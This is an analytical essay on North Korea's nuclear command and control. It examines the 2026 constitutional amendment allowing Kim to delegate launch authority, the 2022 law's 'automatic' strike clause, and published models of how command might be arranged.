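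Until 2026, the constitution's article on military command gave the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, a post Kim holds, command of all the armed forces without singling out nuclear weapons. The assembly adopted a revised constitution on 23 March 2026. According to the translation in the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), Article 89 gives the chairman command over the nuclear forces and says he "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces" to the state nuclear command organisation. Analysts at the institute believe North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command.

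| Text | Who commands nuclear weapons | Can he delegate their use? | Is there an "automatic" strike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | The supreme commander, by final order | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| 2022 law | Kim, with a body to assist him | Not mentioned | Yes, if an attack endangers command |
| Old constitution, Article 103 | No separate provision | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| New constitution, Article 89 | Kim, as chairman | Yes, to the state nuclear command body | Not mentioned |

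### What changed in 2026

For six months the outside world knew Article 89 only through South Korea, whose Unification Ministry had obtained the revised constitution and showed it to reporters on 6 May. North Korea then posted the full text on Naenara, a propaganda website, in November. *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers* (Reddy, 2026) gives the date as Tuesday the 10th, while other outlets say Wednesday.

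The posted text is "largely identical" to the South Korean version, according to The Korea Times' *North Korea posts revised constitution online on propaganda website* (2026). The newspapers that compared the two versions disagree about the small differences, which concern how the cabinet makes decisions and how special courts choose lay judges. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea unveils revised constitution reflecting 'two hostile states' policy* says the posted text gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and the power to delegate their use, the same terms Seoul used in May.

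Translations differ on whether the chairman "may" or "should" delegate. The Institute for the Study of War uses "should" in its main text but "may" in a table in the same article. "May" is almost certainly right. The other accounts, including *North Korea adds territorial clause, expands nuclear powers* (Kwon, 2026), all describe delegation as optional, and it would be extraordinary for a dictator to require himself to delegate.

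In May 2026 many reports presented the 2022 wording as new. Bulin's headline, for example, refers to a constitutional mechanism for an automatic strike if Kim dies, but the article takes its sentence about an automatic strike from the 2022 law on nuclear policy. Article 89 of the constitution does not mention retaliation or Kim's death. A search found no amendment to the 2022 law. Andrei Lankov argues that North Korean officers would feel bound to retaliate because the constitution now requires it, but that duty comes from the 2022 law.

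The headline also misstates the condition. The clause requires an attack by hostile forces, so Kim's death from a heart attack would not trigger it. An attack that cut his communications could trigger it even if he were unhurt.

The new element is the permission to delegate, though it is unclear why Kim would need it. Davenport doubts that a law from a largely symbolic parliament would restrain Kim if he wanted to change his nuclear policy. By the same reasoning, he could have delegated without asking parliament. The permission may matter more to the people who would receive the orders. If Kim vanished in the first hour of a war, a missile crew would have to decide whether an order from anyone else was genuine. Article 89 establishes beforehand that orders from the command body can be lawful.

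The provision allowing Kim to delegate launch authority does not show whether he has already done so, or what would happen if he died first. Unless he had signed something in advance, the command body would then have to rely on the plan mentioned in the 2022 law. North Korea has not published that plan.

The same revision also lets Kim veto laws and dismiss the head of parliament between sessions, and it removes parliament's formal power to recall him. Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of a Bloomberg report, cites two South Korean lawmakers who say the changes to his role were meant to reinforce one-man rule. The preamble makes the "monolithic leadership system of the leader" a founding principle of the state (*Constitution of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (2026)*, translated by Pyongyang Examiner, 2026). Kim has given himself the option of lending some of his power to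 people he appoints, but he has not been forced to share it with his generals. This fits the view that a ruler who fears coups keeps the launch decision to himself, as long as that view allows for delegation in an emergency.

Article 89 fits less well with the idea that such a ruler would trust a machine more than his officers. Kim was free to rewrite the constitution, and he chose to mention an organisation made up of people. This is only weak evidence against a secret machine, because one would not appear in a constitution.

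Some analysts connect the change to two American-backed operations in early 2026. On 3 January American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and took him out of the country. On 28 February Israel, with American support, killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and about 40 senior military figures. North Korea's parliament met a little over three weeks later. Bulin thinks the constitutional changes were probably a response.

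The timing fits a reaction to the killing of Khamenei, which Pyongyang would see as a decapitation strike. But Kim had ordered a rewrite of the constitution in January 2024, to remove the references to unification with the South, and nobody outside North Korea knows when the drafters added the nuclear clause. The "automatic" strike cannot be a reaction to either event, because it was already law in 2022. The deaths of so many Iranian officers alongside their leader also suggest that a command body meeting in Kim's bunker would be of no use to him, because a strike that killed him would probably kill its members as well.

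### What "automatically" may mean

In the English text published by KCNA, the state news agency, the 2022 law says that "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". This wording leaves open who or what would launch the strike.

The rest of the provision makes better sense if people, rather than a machine, are meant to act automatically. A general staff writes plans in advance for officers to carry out, and officers act automatically, in the everyday sense, if they go ahead without waiting for a further order. The condition would also be awkward for a machine to assess. A circuit can detect a dead telephone line, but a person has to judge whether the command system is "in danger", possibly while the line still works.

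When the law came out, Ankit Panda, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Reuters that a technical system like the Soviet Dead Hand seemed unlikely for the moment. He expected "organizational steps" instead. For instance, a senior party official might release the weapons by confirming that Kim had died in the fighting. The Business Standard ran the Reuters analysis as *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*.

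That would be a dead hand whose last step depended on a party official instead of the sensors used in Perimeter. It would avoid the problems with seismometers and broken cables, but one man could then unlock the arsenal by declaring Kim dead. A ruler who fears coups would presumably want the missile crews to demand more than one man's word.

Specialists have interpreted the same law in opposite ways. Stratfor's *North Korea* (2022), a brief report from a risk-analysis firm, says that the law decentralises most launch control, whereas Jun sees a one-man system in which the committee has no real power. They may be describing different moments. Kim decides on an ordinary day, and in a crisis for as long as his orders get through. After an attack on his command, others carry out what he decided earlier. How much they would decide for themselves depends on the unpublished plan. If it gives a list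 of targets and a fixed signal to fire, it is close to a recorded order. If it leaves officers to judge whether the condition for firing has been met, it is pre-delegation, and a frightened commander could mistake a jammed radio for the end of the regime. According to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*, analysts warned at the time that delegating to lower commanders in a crisis could make a catastrophic miscalculation more likely.

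The law also gives Kim a way to avoid depending on anyone after his death. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the law's conditions for nuclear use, which include an actual or imminent attack on the nuclear command body. Kim can therefore fire first, while he is alive and in charge, if he believes a strike is coming. The automatic clause matters if an attack takes him by surprise.

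Jun points to a different condition, a "catastrophic crisis" that threatens the state or the safety of its people. He thinks this could cover a political or economic collapse at home. Kim could then claim a legal right to use nuclear weapons to save his regime from his own population, but the decision would be his. The law does not tie this condition to the automatic clause, so it does not threaten coup plotters with a strike if they kill him.

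The clause seems aimed mainly at Washington and Seoul. In 19FortyFive's *North Korea Showcases to the World Its Dangerous Nuclear Weapons Strategy*, Panda interprets it as an implicit message that neither killing Kim nor cutting him off from his forces would prevent nuclear retaliation. In his speech on the law, Kim named Kill Chain, a South Korean plan to strike the North's missiles, and possibly its leaders, if an attack looked imminent. South Korea's president at the time was spending heavily on the stealth fighters and submarine-launched missiles the plan would need. According to a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, in 2017 the Trump administration privately reviewed and updated its own plans for a decapitation strike.

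All this supports the view that fear of attack motivates such arrangements. It is weak evidence of what a missile crew can do, because North Korea could send the same message with a false announcement.

### Five ways to arrange the command

The most careful public study of Kim's options, Smith and Bernstein's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (2022), appeared just before the law did. Smith and Bernstein worked on it for 18 months under a contract from the Pentagon agency that deals with weapons of mass destruction. They reviewed what other nuclear states had done and the scholarship on North Korean decision-making. They also interviewed more than 20 specialists from intelligence, policy and military backgrounds, inside and outside government. They tested interim findings at a workshop in March 2022, then took revised findings to American and South Korean officials for comment between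 May and July.

None of this let them see inside the system. They call the available evidence "murky at best" and suggest that the regime wants it that way. The study therefore describes the choices Kim could make, along with expert opinion about which he might make.

Feaver's two propositions left a conflict unresolved. Kim's enemies are far stronger than he is, which gives him a reason to delegate launch authority, but one-man rule discourages him from letting anyone else fire the weapons. Smith and Bernstein describe five models.

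| Model | How it would work | What it would cost Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Automaticity | He sends a prepared order when he fears that an attack is about to remove him | Everything depends on him living long enough to send it, and nobody can adapt the order to events |
| Devolution | Authority passes along a fixed line of political succession | He has to identify an heir, who could become a rival |
| Delegation | He decides on nuclear use, then lets commanders settle how | He may hand over too late, or so early that he can no longer end the crisis alive |
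| Pre-delegation | Commanders receive conditional authority, probably at the start of a crisis | Mistaken launches become more likely, and he concedes that others can make such decisions |
| Hybrid | Front-line units have authority over short-range weapons, while he alone controls the long-range ones | The system is more complex, and some officers hold usable weapons |

In the model Smith and Bernstein call "automaticity," or the button on Kim's desk, Kim decides when to launch, and equipment sends out an order that he or his staff recorded earlier, perhaps to launch every available missile at targets on a list. Despite the name, no machine decides anything, so in the terms used so far this is automated order transmission. It suits one-man rule better than any other model. Its weakness is that an enemy missile may arrive before Kim presses the button, and because he knows this, he might press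 it too soon.

Smith and Bernstein also briefly discuss a real dead hand, which would launch nuclear weapons automatically if something happened to Kim. They say it is unclear what such a system would look like or how reliable it could be without a human in the loop. Most of the people they interviewed doubted that it would be viable for North Korea, but Smith and Bernstein do not rule it out. These doubts count against the idea that Kim would hand the decision to a machine, but they are outsiders' judgements from 2022 and concern whether the system would work more than whether he would want it.

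The study explains why a plan to devolve launch authority to a successor cannot stay secret. Launch crews would have to know in advance whose orders to follow if Kim stopped communicating, or they might not believe the orders. The alternate commander would need a separate headquarters, well away from Kim's, and enough practice to run the forces. People would notice these preparations. Most of the specialists thought Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, would probably be the heir until his son grew up. They expected some resistance to her as a woman with few credentials, but more to anyone from outside the family.

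In August 2022 Smith and Bernstein saw no clear evidence of devolution. Article 89 now gives a named organisation a possible claim to issue orders. Giving that role to a committee might let Kim get some of the benefits of devolution without naming an heir. But the committee would need a chairman, who in a crisis could look very much like a successor.

Pre-delegating launch authority to officers would undermine North Korean propaganda, which rests on the claim that only the leader can make the great decisions. Smith and Bernstein argue, in effect, that if a colonel can be trusted with a nuclear war, it becomes harder to explain why officials can't run the economy. Even a dictator secure against coups might therefore refuse to delegate to officers. Delegating to a machine would not raise the question in the same form, because it would not suggest that ministers deserve more freedom.

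The study, written for the Pentagon, gives Kim another possible reason to distrust his officers with retaliation. It suggests that the United States and South Korea could tell North Korean commanders that everyone involved in a nuclear attack would be held accountable and that those who held back would be rewarded. It also suggests offering an heir a "golden parachute" in return for restraint. These offers are close to bribes, which makes the argument that a machine is better because nobody can bribe it seem less far-fetched.

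However, automatic retaliation would not serve the kind of war North Korea seems to be preparing for. A prepared order to fire everything suits what Smith and Bernstein, borrowing from Herman Kahn, call a "spasm" strategy, in which nobody needs to exercise judgement after the order goes out. Limited nuclear strikes require someone to choose the target, see how the enemy reacts and decide whether to fire again or stop. Smith and Bernstein also ask who would order a ceasefire if Kim were dead. An automated launch system could not do so, though a surviving command body could. *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, a paper from IFANS, the research institute of South Korea's diplomatic academy, interprets the law's command provisions as an effort to make this war-fighting posture more credible.

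Smith and Bernstein thought Kim might be moving towards the hybrid. Calling short-range missiles "tactical" would help him explain why officers could have authority over some weapons when propaganda had described all of them as the nation's life. *Research Group on 'Korean Peninsula' FY2022-# 2* (2023), from the Japan Institute of International Affairs, draws a similar line between types of weapon. It argues that even if North Korea reserved its intercontinental missiles for retaliation, a promise not to strike first would not cover its other nuclear forces.

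North Korean missile submarines would have to sail with complete nuclear weapons. Some interviewees imagined captains with orders to fire at set targets unless they received a message not to. The lack of a message would then trigger a launch, but a human captain would still carry it out. Other interviewees thought Kim would find this far too risky and doubted that he would send nuclear weapons to sea soon, though they thought he might try to convince his enemies that he had.

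Smith and Bernstein also suggest that he might pre-delegate widely if he feared an imminent foreign attack, and take back all authority if he felt his hold on power weakening. This is close to the conditional control that Arceneaux predicts for North Korea. In *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), a follow-up for the specialist website 38 North, Smith and Bernstein say that the new law revealed decisions about how command would operate, and that its provisions point to a "balancing act".

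The U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency has assessed that Kim is the sole release authority, but it says he established that authority through public statements and legislation. An analyst who cites both the agency and the law may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

### What outsiders can see

It would be especially useful to know where North Korea keeps its warheads. If a party organ stored them and the army held only the missiles, the arsenal would follow the usual pattern of coup-proofing. Smith and Bernstein diagram such a system to illustrate how automaticity could work, but they do not claim that anyone has observed one.

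The law suggests instead that warheads are kept near their missiles, if Kim's forces obey it. Jun notes that it requires them to be ready to launch on an order "in any conditions and circumstances", a higher level of alert than most small nuclear states maintain. That would be difficult if they first had to drive the warheads across the country. They would also be slow and prone to mistakes if Kim rarely let them practise assembly, for fear of what they might do with a complete weapon. How the warheads are stored is therefore still an open question, and the answer would be the best test of whether Kim puts his fear of coups ahead of his fear of attack.

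North Korea's arsenal is growing. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) estimates that the country had roughly 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and could make material for another 7 to 18 a year. At those rates, it would have material for about 120 to 260 weapons by the middle of 2035. An arsenal of that size would be much harder for Kim to control personally.

Much of the growth is in short-range weapons for use in Korea. North Korea said in 2022 that it might soon deploy tactical nuclear weapons with front-line units, and it has since developed several new short-range ballistic and cruise missiles. The Institute for the Study of War links this to Article 89. Mobile launchers hidden in remote areas are harder to destroy but easier to cut off from headquarters, and a launcher cut off from Kim is useless unless someone else can authorize a launch. The institute calls the option to delegate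 a necessary but insufficient step and says it is unclear whether Kim would be willing to use it.

If officers near the border hold authority over nuclear missiles, their authority is the strongest physical evidence for the view that fear of attack outweighs a ruler's wish to keep personal control. Tests and parades show the missiles but not who has authority to launch them. A battery 30 kilometres from the border may have conventional warheads, or nuclear ones that nobody can arm without a code from Pyongyang.

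North Korea also rehearses nuclear strikes. Han describes repeated simulations of tactical strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts, and concludes that they demonstrate advanced proficiency in command and control, authenticating orders and handling nuclear material in wartime. That may overstate what the exercises show, because the regime decides what foreigners see of them, and a missile that lands on target proves little about how the order reached its crew. But a force that practises authenticating orders expects people to receive them, so the exercises point towards human crews acting on orders. This is compatible with both Kim's sole control and delegation, and doesn't support automated launch. A drill in which the command body took over from an absent Kim would reveal much more.

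According to Kwon, the permission to delegate gives a constitutional basis to the "nuclear trigger", North Korea's system for managing its nuclear weapons. That would make the trigger an arrangement of authority at least as much as a piece of equipment, although its name suggests a device that fires the weapons. Park Won-gon, a professor at Ewha Womans University in Seoul, told the newspaper that the new framework could let a nuclear response go ahead automatically even if Kim could not make a decision, but he did not say that a computer would launch it. A network that carries and checks orders would be equally useful to a dictator who gives every order himself and to a committee acting in his place, so one cannot tell which of them it serves without knowing whose orders it accepts.

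An automatic dead hand would need sensors to recognise an attack, as Perimeter did. There is no public evidence that North Korea has built any for this purpose, which makes it less likely that such a system exists. But some sensors, such as seismometers, are cheap and easy to hide, so the lack of evidence counts for less than it would if the system needed satellites or large radars.

At the Workers' Party congress in February 2026, Kim ordered the development of AI and space technology for national defence. A new article of the constitution also obliges the state to develop defence science. The Institute for the Study of War lists AI among the capabilities that the regime wants to improve, along with uncrewed systems, missiles and cyberwarfare. None of this concerns launch authority, and most other armies also want AI for their drones. The congress is therefore not evidence that Kim would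 rather give launch authority to machines than to generals.

### Kim and his generals

Kim's record with his commanders is better evidence of distrust than anything in the legal texts. Smith and Bernstein report that turnover among senior military leaders has been exceptionally high compared with his father's and grandfather's time, and suggest that he may greatly distrust the military. To delegate or pre-delegate launch authority, he would have to trust officers to carry out his wishes when he could no longer supervise them.

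Their evidence ends in 2022. The Institute for the Study of War has since described a wider change in the elite, in which Kim has sped up the retirement of men whose parents fought or served alongside his grandfather. These families' standing in the regime did not depend on him. Their replacements owe him more, so he might find them easier to trust. The purges could therefore be a sign that he will never delegate launch authority, or a way of finding people he trusts enough to hold it.

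Like Xi's removal of his missile commanders, these dismissals fit both the first and second views. But Kim has had reason to distrust his officers for years, and there is still no sign that he has built an automated launch system. His only published response to the danger of decapitation is an advance plan and a body of people he can appoint and dismiss.

The membership of that body would reveal more than the article that empowers it. If its members are relatives and party officials, Kim has found a way to keep nuclear authority from the army even after his death. If they are mainly missile officers with their own bunker and communications, he has accepted a risk that a ruler preoccupied with coups would be expected to refuse.
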